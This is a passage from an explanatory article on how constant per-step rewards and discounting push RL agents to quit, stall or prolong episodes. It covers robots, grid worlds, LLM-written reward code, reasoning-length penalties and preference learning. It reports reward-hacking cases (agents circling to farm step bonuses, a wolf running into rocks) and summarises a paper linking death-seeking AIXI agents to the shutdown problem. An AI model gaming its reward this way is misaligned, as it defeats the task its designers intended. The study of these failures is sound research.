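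The results were less encouraging on mountain car. With the original 19 reward models, making the task continuing improved performance at every γ from 0.3 upwards, and at γ = 0.99 it reduced episodes by an average of 153 steps. Performance was still poor at γ above 0.9. Knox and Stone suspect that this was partly because the learning algorithm mostly updated states near the car's current position. All value estimates began at 0, so states where the agent had already collected positive reward had higher estimates than states it had never tried.

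They tested this explanation on the grid at γ = 0.99 with an algorithm that also favoured nearby states. Half of the robots using it needed 250 moves or more to reach the goal for the first time, compared with a median of 70 for robots that updated all states equally. Removing the ending corrects the optimal policy, but an algorithm may still fail to find that policy.

In another experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the goal was. The continuing version still did much better than the episodic one among robots that updated all states equally. This matters because many real tasks have a quick way to fail as well as a way to succeed.

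They also mention, but didn't test, a remedy that still lets the episode end. The agent could act as if the terminal state gave a positive reward forever. This would compensate it for the approval it loses by finishing, much as the corrected last step in the previous section compensates it for losing a constant bonus.

### A bonus for staying upright

Designers deliberately give many simulated walking robots a survival bonus. In Hopper, a one-legged robot in Gymnasium, the goal is to move forward without falling over. According to the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, by default the agent receives a "healthy" reward of 1 per step and the episode ends when the robot becomes unhealthy. The two-legged Walker2d has the same default bonus, plus a reward for forward movement and a penalty for control effort.

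Designers decide what counts as healthy, for example by setting a permitted range of heights. In a guide to loading other robots, the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* advises choosing this range to suit the robot, and uses 0.48 to 0.68 for a four-legged one. A robot that stands still within its range collects the whole survival bonus.

At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step is equivalent to a penalty of 99 for ending the episode, or 100 if the agent doesn't receive the bonus on the step that ends it. MushroomRL's source code for Hopper sets γ = 0.99, a healthy reward of 1 and a limit of 1,000 steps by default. At the same γ, each unit of healthy bonus per step also adds 99 to the penalty for falling in the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, a two-legged robot with a torso and arms.

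Walking robots have no goal that ends the episode, so the bonus can't make them refuse to finish. It can, however, make them unwilling to walk. Suppose that standing still earns a bonus of b on every step and is perfectly safe. Hopping forward earns b + v, but on each step the robot falls with probability p. Ignoring control costs, the two returns are

Standing: b/(1−γ)

Hopping: (b + v)/(1 − γ(1−p))

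Hopping is better when p < v(1−γ)/(bγ). With b = v = 1 and γ = 0.99, the robot should hop only if it falls on fewer than about one step in 99. A robot that falls once every 50 steps on average would get an expected discounted return of 67 for hopping and 100 for standing still. At γ = 0.999, hopping is worthwhile only if the robot falls on fewer than one step in 999.

Hopping is the optimal policy for a robot that can hop with few falls. But an agent that is still learning falls often, and it may learn to stand still before it hops well enough for hopping to yield a higher return. The higher the discount factor, the more skill the agent needs before it should prefer hopping.

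Subtracting the bonus during training would solve this particular problem. With b = 0, standing still earns nothing, so hopping is better however often the robot falls. But the bonus is also useful because it discourages falling. Suppose a robot can either lunge forward, earning 3 per step for 20 steps before it falls, or move steadily forever, earning 0.5 per step. At γ = 0.99 and without a bonus, the lunge is worth 54.6 and the steady gait 50. A bonus of 1 per step raises these values to 72.8 and 150, so the robot should now choose the steady gait.

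A constant reward of 1 per step until the pole falls correctly describes the task of balancing a pole on a cart, because survival is the entire task. Prolonging the episode therefore does no harm. If the agent can keep the pole up forever, doing so is best at every γ above 0.

A high discount factor even helps in pole balancing. With a bonus of 1 per step, the returns for a pole that falls after 200 steps and one that never falls differ by less than a millionth at γ = 0.9. The returns are 86.6 and 100 at γ = 0.99, and 181 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0, a constant bonus would give the agent no guidance, because every move that earns it has the same value. Knox and Stone note that TAMER has taught pole balancing at γ = 0, but its trainers could reward good moves and punish bad ones.

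Whether a survival bonus is safe therefore depends on what ends the episode. If only failure can end it, continuing earns the bonus and serves the task, although the bonus may make the agent too cautious. If success can also end it, the goal reward has to exceed γc/(1−γ) for the agent to do better by finishing than by prolonging the episode.

### Per-step bonuses in reward code written by language models

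Language models sometimes add survival bonuses to tasks that end when the agent succeeds. Wang and colleagues call the result reward flooding, where small rewards on many steps together outweigh the reward for completing the task.

In one example, an agent in a grid world must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a function that gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The trained agent walked in circles and completed the task in only about 5% of episodes.

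With the paper's discount factor of 0.99 and a goal worth 1, circling is worthwhile if the average bonus exceeds about 0.01 per step. A circling agent has to turn as well as walk, but it passes this threshold if slightly more than half of its actions are forward steps. At γ = 0.9, the same function would have a threshold of 0.11, and circling could not beat an adjacent goal. Wang and colleagues didn't vary γ, so this comparison is calculated from their settings, not measured.

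Another reward function for the same task gave one-time bonuses for picking up the key and opening the door, plus 0.01 for each step the agent held the key. At γ = 0.99, holding the key forever would earn a discounted total of 1, as much as a goal worth 1. The agent succeeded 29% of the time in a short trial run. After receiving the results and a diagnosis, the model removed the holding bonus and added a reward for reaching new parts of the grid. Success rose to 67% in the next trial, and to 99% after further revisions and full training. Each revision changed several parts of the code, so the improvement can't be credited to removing the bonus alone.

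The instructions for these revisions included a flat rule against per-step bonuses. To find out how much such advice helped, Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback on two tasks:

| Feedback to the model | Key, door and goal | Corridor with a key |
|---|---|---|
| Training results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Results and general warnings about common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Results, warnings and a diagnosis of the latest run | 97.6% | 86.7% |

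The figures are average success rates after full training. General warnings made a clear difference on the corridor task, but results on the other task varied so much between runs that the gain there could be chance. The warnings also covered rewards that were too weak and mistakes about the environment's interface, so the comparison doesn't show how much the rule against per-step bonuses contributed.

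Newer or larger models may avoid the problem without a diagnosis. Wang and colleagues gave three models a full description of the interface and advised them to prefer one-time rewards to repeated ones. On the task with the key, door and goal, first attempts then led to average success rates of 79.2% for Haiku 4.5, 91.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Haiku's first attempts had averaged 58.3% with the original, shorter prompt. Adding diagnoses and revisions to the fuller prompt brought no statistically reliable improvement for any of the three.

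A rule against per-step bonuses can also be wrong for the task, as it was for the walking robots. Wang and colleagues' program warned the model of reward hacking whenever the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. Hopper and a similar running task don't define success, so the program recorded a success rate of 0 in every run and issued the warning every time. The model then removed parts of the reward that had been helping. Hopper agents trained with these revised rewards reached an average return of 525, compared with 882 for agents trained for the same total number of episodes on the standard reward, which includes the healthy bonus.

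## When does a living penalty make an agent end the episode early?

Designers often give an agent a small penalty at every step so that it reaches the goal quickly. The penalty also makes every other way of ending the episode more attractive, including ending it without reaching the goal.

In the corridor, let the penalty be p per step, including the last, and let the goal be d steps away. Quitting takes one step and returns −p. Walking to the goal also costs p on the first step, so quitting saves only the penalties on the d − 1 steps after that. Those are worth

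γp + γ²p + … + γᵈ⁻¹p = pγ(1−γᵈ⁻¹)/(1−γ)

The agent gives up the goal reward, which is worth Rγᵈ⁻¹ at the start. Quitting is therefore better than advancing when

p > Rγᵈ⁻²(1−γ)/(1−γᵈ⁻¹)

At γ = 1 this becomes p > R/(d−1), which is the goal reward divided by the number of steps that quitting saves. One step from the goal, the agent never gains by quitting, because both choices take one step. Waiting is never best at any distance, since it costs p and brings the goal no closer. For R = 10, the thresholds are:

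| Steps from the goal | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.12 | 2.46 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.0064 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

The threshold for a living penalty depends on the distance to the goal, unlike the threshold for a survival bonus, because the agent must choose between two endings at different times. A penalty of 2.12 at γ = 0.9 is equivalent to a bonus of 19.08 for ending the episode. The agent can quit and get 19.08 now, or walk to the goal and get 29.08 four steps later, which is also worth 19.08 after discounting. If the goal were further away, discounting would reduce the larger reward more, and quitting would be better.

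Lowering γ protects against a survival bonus but makes a living penalty more likely to cause early quitting, because it shrinks the goal reward at the end more than the penalties near the start. Suppose the goal is 50 steps away and worth 10, and each step has a penalty of 0.05. Without discounting, walking to the goal returns 7.5 and quitting returns −0.05. At γ = 0.9, the goal reward is worth only 0.06 at the start, while the penalties add up to 0.50. Walking then returns −0.44, so the agent does better by quitting.

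A designer could raise the goal reward R, but at a low γ it may have to be very large. With a living penalty of p = 1 per step and a goal 50 steps away, R must exceed 49 at γ = 1 and about 1,563 at γ = 0.9. A smaller change is to penalize quitting by γp/(1−γ), which is 9 for p = 1 and γ = 0.9. This cancels the bonus for quitting that the living penalty effectively creates, and makes walking to the goal better from every distance.

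### A step cost and a goal reward can be the same incentive

If an episode can end in only one way, a living penalty has no early exit to favour. A reward of −1 on each of T steps then has a return of

−(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ) = (γᵀ−1)/(1−γ)

With a penalty of 1 per step until the agent reaches the goal on step T, the discounted return equals that of a goal reward of γ/(1−γ) received on step T, minus a constant of 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, a five-step walk has a return of −4.095 under the penalty and 5.905 under a goal reward of 9. The difference is 10 for every arrival time, including never, so the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Any positive goal reward gives the same ranking. Using both a step penalty and a goal reward at γ below 1 therefore doesn't make the optimal agent hurry more than either would alone.

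A step cost and a goal reward are no longer equivalent at γ = 1. The step cost makes the agent minimise its average number of steps, while the goal reward makes it maximise only its chance of reaching the goal.

### Discounting makes an agent gamble on its arrival time

Under either reward, an agent with γ below 1 maximises the average of γᵀ, where T is its arrival time. It can therefore prefer a route that is slower on average but has a more variable arrival time.

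Suppose one route always takes 5 steps, and another takes 1 or 11 with equal probability. At γ = 0.9, the average of γᵀ is 0.590 for the sure route and (0.9 + 0.9¹¹)/2 = 0.607 for the gamble. The agent should therefore gamble, even though this takes one step longer on average. Arriving four steps early raises γᵀ by 0.31, while arriving six steps late lowers it by only 0.28, because each extra step of delay lowers γᵀ by less than the one before. Above γ ≈ 0.921, the sure route is better.

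The agent may even accept a risk of never reaching a terminal state. At γ = 0.9, a route that takes one step half the time and otherwise leaves the agent stuck forever has an average γᵀ of 0.45, compared with 0.35 for a route that always takes 10 steps. Under a penalty of 1 per step, the discounted return is −10 if the agent gets stuck and −6.5 if it takes the ten-step route. The risky route averages −5.5, so the agent prefers it. Without discounting, getting stuck would give a return of negative infinity, and the agent would never take the risk.

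### Putting off a penalty at the end

Discounting shrinks a delayed penalty just as it shrinks a delayed goal reward, so an agent that is penalized when the episode ends has a reason to postpone the ending. At γ = 0.9, a final penalty of 10 is worth −10 if the episode ends now, −3.49 if it ends ten steps later, and 0 if it never ends.

Discounting makes later penalties count for less, which is helpful when the episode ends in failure. If an agent's only feedback is a penalty for letting a bicycle fall, discounting gives it a reason to keep the bicycle upright for longer, even if a fall is certain. At γ = 1, an agent that is sure to fall would get the same return however long it lasted. Discounting also makes the agent avoid uncertainty about when a penalty will arrive, whereas it favours such uncertainty for rewards. For example, at γ = 0.9 the agent prefers a certain fall after 5 steps to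 an even chance of falling after 1 step or 11, although the gamble delays the fall to 6 steps on average.

A living penalty and a penalty for ending pull in opposite directions. Let K be the charge for quitting. Waiting one step before quitting is better than quitting now when

K > γp/(1−γ)

This is the same value as the charge that makes walking better from any distance. In the corridor, a designer can safely set the charge above this value, because walking beats both quitting and waiting. But if a locked door blocks the goal, with p = 1, γ = 0.9 and K = 10, quitting returns −11 and waiting forever returns −10, so the agent waits at the door and never ends the episode.

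### Step costs in a grid with two exits

Russell and Norvig's 4×3 grid world, a standard teaching example, shows how the best policy changes with the step cost when there is a good exit and a bad one. In the version used by Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, a robot starts in the top left corner. The exit in the bottom right corner is worth 1, and the exit just above it is worth −1. A wall fills one of the other cells. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1. A robot that bumps into a wall stays where it is. At γ = 1, the best policies are:

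| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits for ever |
| Between −0.0221 and 0 | Reach the good exit without any risk of slipping into the bad one |
| −0.04 | Take the long, safe way round, with a small risk in two cells |
| Between −0.4278 and −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the good exit, even past the bad one |
| Below −1.6284 | From the start, walk to the bad exit because it is nearer |

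In the second range, the robot is so cautious that in the cell beside the bad exit it pushes against the wall until a random slip moves it up or down. With a living penalty of −0.04, a robot in the third cell of the top row walks seven cells to the good exit instead of taking the three-cell route past the bad one. With a somewhat larger penalty, it takes the shorter route.

The last row follows the same logic as the corridor. From the start, the bad exit is four moves away and the good exit is five. If the robot never slipped, the extra move would raise its exit reward by 2, so it would switch to the bad exit when the penalty per step exceeded 2. With slips, it switches at about 1.63. More training wouldn't correct this, because walking into the bad exit is the best policy for that reward function.

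### An agent that left the room, and a wolf that hit a rock

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) retells a colleague's story about an agent learning to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty. Negative rewards were common and positive ones were hard to get, so the agent learned to end the episode by walking out of bounds. Irpan cautions that he heard the story secondhand and has seen no video of it.

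The threshold formula assumes that the agent can reach the goal reliably. Suppose an agent five steps from the goal in the corridor still fails nine times out of ten, and each failed attempt also takes five steps and ends with no reward. Its expected goal reward is 1 instead of 10, and the penalty at which it should quit falls from 2.12 to 0.21. A penalty that is harmless to a skilled agent can therefore teach an unskilled one to quit immediately, which leaves it no practice at reaching the goal.

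The wolves in a game that became popular on Chinese social media seem to have gone through such a stage. According to ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, a newsletter issue based on an article in the Chinese technology press, a wolf got 10 points for catching a sheep and lost 1 for running into a rock and 0.1 for every second that passed. After 20,000 training iterations, the designers found that the wolves were getting worse at catching sheep and had learned to run into the rock instead.

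Without discounting, a failed chase that lasts over 10 seconds loses more reward than hitting the rock. If the game has no time limit, a wolf that never catches anything would do better to hit the rock at any discount factor above about 0.91 per second. But a sheep is worth 100 seconds of penalties, so a competent wolf should hunt. One of the designers, Sdust, blamed too little training, and the wolf learned to catch sheep after more iterations. The rewards may still have slowed its learning by making the rock the better choice while it could not yet catch sheep.

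### An idealised agent whose rewards change sign

A living penalty can make every reward negative, so that no success makes up for the steps it takes. Some methods that learn rewards from demonstrations can also produce such a reward function. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) analyses this case for AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment. No computer could run AIXI exactly.

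The probabilities AIXI assigns to what it might observe next can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it observes nothing more and takes no more actions. For example, if an action can lead to only two observations, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, the agent dies with probability 0.2.

They prove that, for an agent that maximises its return, dying in this sense is equivalent to entering the zero-reward loop that can replace a terminal state. Two theorems follow for a version of the agent that knows its environment, provided that at least one available action has a value other than 0:

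- If rewards are never negative, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately.
- If rewards are always negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

The proofs compare the value of staying alive with the value of death, which is 0. Staying alive has positive value in the first case and negative value in the second. Subtracting 1 from every reward can therefore turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it, because the subtraction lowers the value of staying alive but leaves the value of death unchanged.

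Neither theorem depends on distance or the discount factor, because a sum of negative rewards is negative however the agent discounts them. The corridor threshold depends on both only because the corridor mixes penalties with a positive goal reward. Neither theorem applies to rewards between −0.5 and 0.5, where the agent would again have to weigh the positive rewards it could collect against the penalties.

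An agent that must learn about its environment behaves less predictably. AIXI becomes more confident that its environment is safe each time it survives a risk, because it can't learn from the only contrary evidence, its own death. Along the path it follows, its estimate of the chance of dying tends to 0 even if the true chance doesn't. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

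Martin and colleagues connect the result to the shutdown problem, the concern that an intelligent agent may resist being switched off. They tentatively suggest giving an agent negative rewards, so that it would destroy itself once it became capable enough, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. They acknowledge that a self-destructive agent would also be a safety risk, and that a safe way for it to end itself would be hard to design. Nothing in the reward makes the agent choose an ending that is harmless to others. They also warn that practical agents may behave differently from their idealised ones.

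### Shortening the reasoning of language models

Reasoning language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and longer reasoning takes more time and computing power. If each token (a word or part of a word) counts as a step and a correct answer counts as the goal, developers can shorten the reasoning with a penalty per token or a γ below 1.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, chose discounting. In their theoretical model, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the return is the average of γ^(τ−1) over correct answers, with wrong answers counting as 0. Here τ is the step on which the answer ends. For γ close to 1, this is approximately

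P × [1 − (1−γ)(L−1)]

where P is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average length of the correct ones. As γ approaches 1, the second term vanishes, so accuracy comes first and length only breaks ties. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of possible policies and a limit on answer length, there is always some γ below 1 above which the best policy has the highest attainable accuracy and, among the policies that share it, the shortest correct answers.

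The proof does not show that every γ below 1 is safe. One of their examples compares a slower policy that always succeeds with a faster one that succeeds with probability p. If p = 0.9 and the slower policy takes one or two extra steps with equal probability, the slower policy is better only when γ is above about 0.932. When episodes are thousands of tokens long, γ has to be much closer to 1. Saving 100 tokens is worth as much as a relative increase in the success rate of about 10% at γ = 0.999, or about 1% at γ = 0.9999.

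The experiments multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each reasoning token, but did not discount the separate reward for correct formatting. When the discount covered the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by about 0.5% to 1%, and the models sometimes left out formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. A penalty also kept each update close to a recent copy of the model, because a model that changes too fast can learn to stop early and forget how to reason.

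Compared with the same training at γ = 1, the discounted models gave these results:

| Model | Test | Accuracy at γ = 1 | Accuracy with discounting | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 22% |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 37% |
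| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 37% |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 43% |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2% | 27.4% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1% | 34.8% | 14% |

The reductions in length are consistent, but the large gains in accuracy are less certain. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's gain amounts to fewer than two problems. Ayoub and colleagues also tried several discount factors and reported the one that gave the shortest answers without lowering training accuracy below its level at γ = 1, so the table shows how much a well-chosen γ could shorten answers. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values of γ kept shortening the answers but could reduce accuracy. Average answer lengths in the table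 were under 1,300 tokens even without discounting, so the results may not carry over to models that reason for much longer.

Ayoub and colleagues write that a small negative reward per step is equivalent to discounting in this setting, which is nearly true for correct answers but not for wrong ones. A penalty of 0.0001 per token and a γ of 0.9999 both reduce the reward for a correct 1,000-token answer from 1 to about 0.9. When a reasoning episode ends in a wrong answer, discounting leaves the reward at 0 regardless of length, while a token penalty makes the total reward more negative with each token.

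On a hard question, the choice between discounting and a per-token penalty can determine whether the model should try at all. Suppose that 1,000 tokens of reasoning would raise the chance of a correct answer from 0 to 2%, and that a correct answer earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9999 and no penalty, trying has an expected return of about 0.018 and giving up has a return of 0, so the model should try. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token and no discounting, the expected return from trying is 0.02 − 0.1 = −0.08, so the model does better by answering immediately and getting the question wrong. Trying would be worthwhile if the penalty were below 0.00002 per token.

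## What happens to the constant when the reward is learned from people?

In the examples so far, a designer chose the constant added to the reward at each step. Many systems instead learn a reward function from people, using either demonstrations of a task or judgements about which of two attempts is better. Reward functions that differ only by a constant often fit such data equally well. The constant's size and sign then depend on details of the learning method that nobody chose with the constant in mind.

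Adding a constant c to the reward does no harm in a continuing task with γ below 1, but in the corridor it can make walking to the goal suboptimal. The thresholds for a survival bonus and a living penalty set the safe range for c. At γ = 0.9, an agent at the start should walk to the goal only if c is between −2.12 and 1.11. It should quit if c is lower and wait forever if c is higher. At γ = 0.99, the range is −2.46 to 0.10, so even a small positive constant can make waiting forever optimal.

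### A classifier's score as the reward

Adversarial imitation learning trains an agent to copy an expert without access to the expert's reward. A classifier estimates the probability D that a single step (a state and an action) came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward rises with D, so the agent learns to act like the expert. The classifier and the agent train together, and the rewards change as both improve.

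Three formulas for turning D into a reward are common. All three rise with D, but they differ in sign:

| D | −log(1−D) | log D | log D − log(1−D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | −2.303 | −2.197 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.303 | −0.105 | 2.197 |

Since D lies between 0 and 1, log D and log(1−D) are both negative. The reward −log(1−D) is therefore always positive and acts as a survival bonus, while the reward log D is always negative and acts as a living penalty.

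The effect is clearest when the agent imitates the expert perfectly. The classifier can't distinguish their steps, so it outputs D = 0.5 for all of them and the reward is the same at every step. At γ = 0.99, a constant reward of 0.693 is equivalent to a penalty of about 69 for ending the episode, even if the expert always finished as fast as possible.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Suppose the agent does the same but goes back to the first state once before finishing. The best possible classifier gives D = 1/2 for the step from the first state to the second, D = 2/3 for the step into the goal and D = 0 for the step back. With natural logarithms, the corresponding rewards, −log(1−D), are 0.693, 1.099 and 0.

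At γ = 0.99, the expert's route then returns 1.78 and the route with the detour returns 2.44. The step back earns nothing, but it lets the agent collect the first reward again. The expert's route has the higher return only if γ is below about 0.73. The classifier would change as the agent changed, so this comparison applies to one moment in training and may not predict the final behaviour.

To test how much the reward's sign alone can achieve, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5 for every step and trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The agent had no demonstrations and received a reward of 0.693 per step whatever it did. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. With Hopper's usual survival bonus and time limit, a robot that stayed upright without going anywhere would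 score roughly the same. A good result on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the classifier has learned anything about the expert.

The same formula, −log(1−D), failed as a reward when the task was to finish quickly. People used a virtual reality headset to record demonstrations of a simulated robot arm reaching a block or pushing one block next to another. With 600 demonstrations, the agent completely failed to learn the expert's behaviour.

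Allowing the reward to take both signs isn't enough to solve the problem. Early in training, the classifier easily recognises the agent's clumsy steps, so D is low and log D − log(1−D) is mostly negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents with this reward often learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

### Learning a reward for the time after the end

All three formulas leave the reward after termination at 0. Kostrikov and colleagues instead represent the end of an episode as a state that loops back to itself, and let the classifier score the loop like any other step. If r(end) is the learned reward for one step in the loop, the last real step has a return of

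r(last step) + γ × r(end)/(1−γ)

With the second term, the constant no longer favours long episodes if D is 0.5 everywhere, including in the loop, because every policy then gets 0.693/(1−γ) in total. If the expert finishes and the agent doesn't, steps in the loop appear mainly in the expert's data, so D rises for those steps and the reward for finishing rises too.

This resembles the corrected last step in De Asis and colleagues' method, except that the demonstrations determine the reward after the episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues tried computing the term from the formula, but training was much less stable than when they added loop steps to the training data. Their algorithm adds the loop only if the last state is terminal. With this change, agents learned both robot arm tasks from the same kind of human demonstrations.

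*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) gives the same explanation of the problem and points out two drawbacks of the fix. Someone has to modify each environment to include the extra state, and finite-horizon tasks become infinite-horizon tasks.

### Comparing clips cancels the constant

Knox and Stone found that people who reward an agent directly tend to be too generous. Comparisons avoid this bias because the person only chooses the better of two short clips of the agent's behaviour. The usual model adds up the predicted rewards in each clip. The larger the difference between the totals, the higher the probability it assigns to the person preferring the clip with the higher total.

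Let R₁ and R₂ be the totals. If both clips have k steps, adding c to every reward has no effect on the difference, but if the second clip has m steps, part of the constant remains:

(R₁ + kc) − (R₂ + kc) = R₁ − R₂

(R₁ + kc) − (R₂ + mc) = R₁ − R₂ + (k − m)c

When the clips are equal in length, discounting within them doesn't help identify the constant c, because adding c still raises both totals by the same amount. More such comparisons don't help either, since c doesn't change the probability of any of their outcomes.

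*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons between clips of equal length, one to two seconds long, to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The researchers removed every episode ending that the agent could perceive. In the robot tasks, falling over brought a penalty, which the agent had to learn about, instead of ending the episode. In the Atari games, the game still reset, but the agent wasn't told, so it experienced one continuous episode.

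They said they made the change because an ending reveals something about the task even when the agent can't see the reward. It also made the constant harmless. Since comparisons left the position of the rewards "underdetermined", they shifted the predicted rewards to an average of 0 before training.

Centring the rewards on an average of 0 would not have been safe if episodes could still end. Suppose the goal is 20 steps away along a corridor and worth 10. An agent that always walks to the goal earns an average of 0.5 per step, so centring subtracts 0.5 from each reward. From that distance, quitting is better than walking to the goal if the subtraction exceeds 0.17 at γ = 0.9 or 0.48 at γ = 0.99, so the centred reward favours quitting at the start at either discount factor.

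Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, list other ways to fix the constant, such as squeezing predicted rewards into a fixed range or penalising large parameters in the reward model. They point out that papers using these methods don't discuss what the methods assume about the people's goals. They also suspect that researchers often force episodes to a fixed length partly because learning from comparisons works badly when lengths vary.

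### Regret instead of summed reward

People may not judge a clip by the reward within it. Knox and colleagues describe two clips from a task that gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. In one clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts no preference, but most people would presumably prefer the first.

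They propose that people judge clips by regret, which measures how much value the agent's choices lose. The regret of action a in state s is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where V*(s) is the value of the best available action. One step from the goal in the corridor at γ = 0.9, the regret is 0 for entering, 1 for waiting once and 10 for quitting.

Adding a constant to every reward can change the preferences this model predicts. Adding 2 makes waiting forever worth 20 and entering the goal worth 12. Waiting then has a regret of 0 and entering has a regret of 8, so the predicted preference switches from entering to waiting. A person who prefers to see the agent enter the goal therefore provides evidence against that constant.

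Knox and colleagues prove that preferences based on regret identify the set of optimal policies, even if the learner doesn't know the person's γ. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of every pair of clips of a given length, from people who follow the regret model. The same guarantee fails for preferences based on summed reward when episodes can vary in length. It also fails for single-step clips, because the sum is then just the first reward and doesn't depend on γ.

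The group tested both models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared three-step clips of a van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van received a reward of 50 for reaching its destination, −50 for hitting a sheep and usually −1 or −2 per move. The regret model predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing.

The difference in the resulting behaviour depended on clips in which the episode ended early. Knox and colleagues filled such clips up to three steps with steps in a loop after the end, and fixed the reward in the loop at 0. A clip with two real moves then contains 2c and a clip with three contains 3c, so the constant no longer cancels. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best possible, the policies scored as follows without the pairs that contained these clips:

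| Model of preference | Score without early endings |
|---|---|
| Summed reward | −12.7 |
| Regret | 0.999 |

With those pairs included, both models led to nearly optimal policies when the learner had all the data. The failure was therefore due to missing information about endings, although this result comes from a single task in which the experimenters had taught people the rewards.

The repair assumes that people place no value on the time after an episode ends. Knox and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, since finishing may free the agent for other useful work. A person who thinks this way would favour early endings more than the task's reward does.

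The regret model requires people to recognise the best behaviour, but *SP3O* (2026) objects that they may not know it. The paper proposes a model in which a person only has to guess how well the policy in the clip would continue. This guess includes rewards after the clip, so a constant affects it whenever the two clips would leave different numbers of steps before the end. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), summed reward remains appealing because it makes learning simpler and much existing research builds on it.

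### When a learner mistakes regret for reward

Suppose that people judge behavior by regret, but the learning program assumes they judge it by summed reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that the program then learns the optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is the negative of regret. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every other action.

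Using the exact advantage as the reward preserves the task's optimal policy at any discount factor. The advantage equals the task's reward plus matched shaping with the optimal values as the potential, so an agent can identify the best action from the next reward alone.

Comparisons of equal-length clips determine the advantage only up to a constant. If the program adds a positive constant to it, a loop may have a positive total reward, in which case an undiscounted agent will never finish. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will always finish, even when it should not.

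Knox and colleagues tested this prediction in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grids with artificial preferences. They compared an agent that treated the learned function as a reward and planned ahead with one that simply chose the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total reward correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. The prediction came from a study of 90 such grids, so this result is weaker evidence than an independent test would provide. Adding steps after the end of an episode brought the highest score in each state closer to 0, but often left an arbitrary bias for or against ending.

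Choosing the action with the highest score, which amounts to acting at γ = 0, avoids the problem because a constant shifts all the scores in a state equally. The language model systems that Knox and colleagues reviewed, including ChatGPT, work in much the same way. They learn from comparisons of single responses and treat each response as a complete task, so the constant can't affect which response is best. If a developer used the same learned reward to optimise whole conversations at a higher γ, the constant would become a bonus or penalty for each further turn. The comparisons of single responses wouldn't determine that constant or the right γ.

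### Watching behaviour with the wrong discount factor

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behavior, usually by assuming that the agent acts optimally or nearly so. The observer must also assume a discount factor, and a wrong one can badly distort the inferred reward.

Suppose that quitting the corridor gives a reward of 1, entering the goal gives 10 and the agent's γ is 0.5. The agent walks to the goal from four steps away, where the goal's discounted value is 1.25, and quits from five steps away, where it is 0.625. An observer who knows γ and the reward for quitting can conclude that the goal's reward is between 8 and 16. An observer who assumes γ = 0.99 will put it between 1.03 and 1.04, because with so little discounting only a narrow range of rewards is consistent with the switch.

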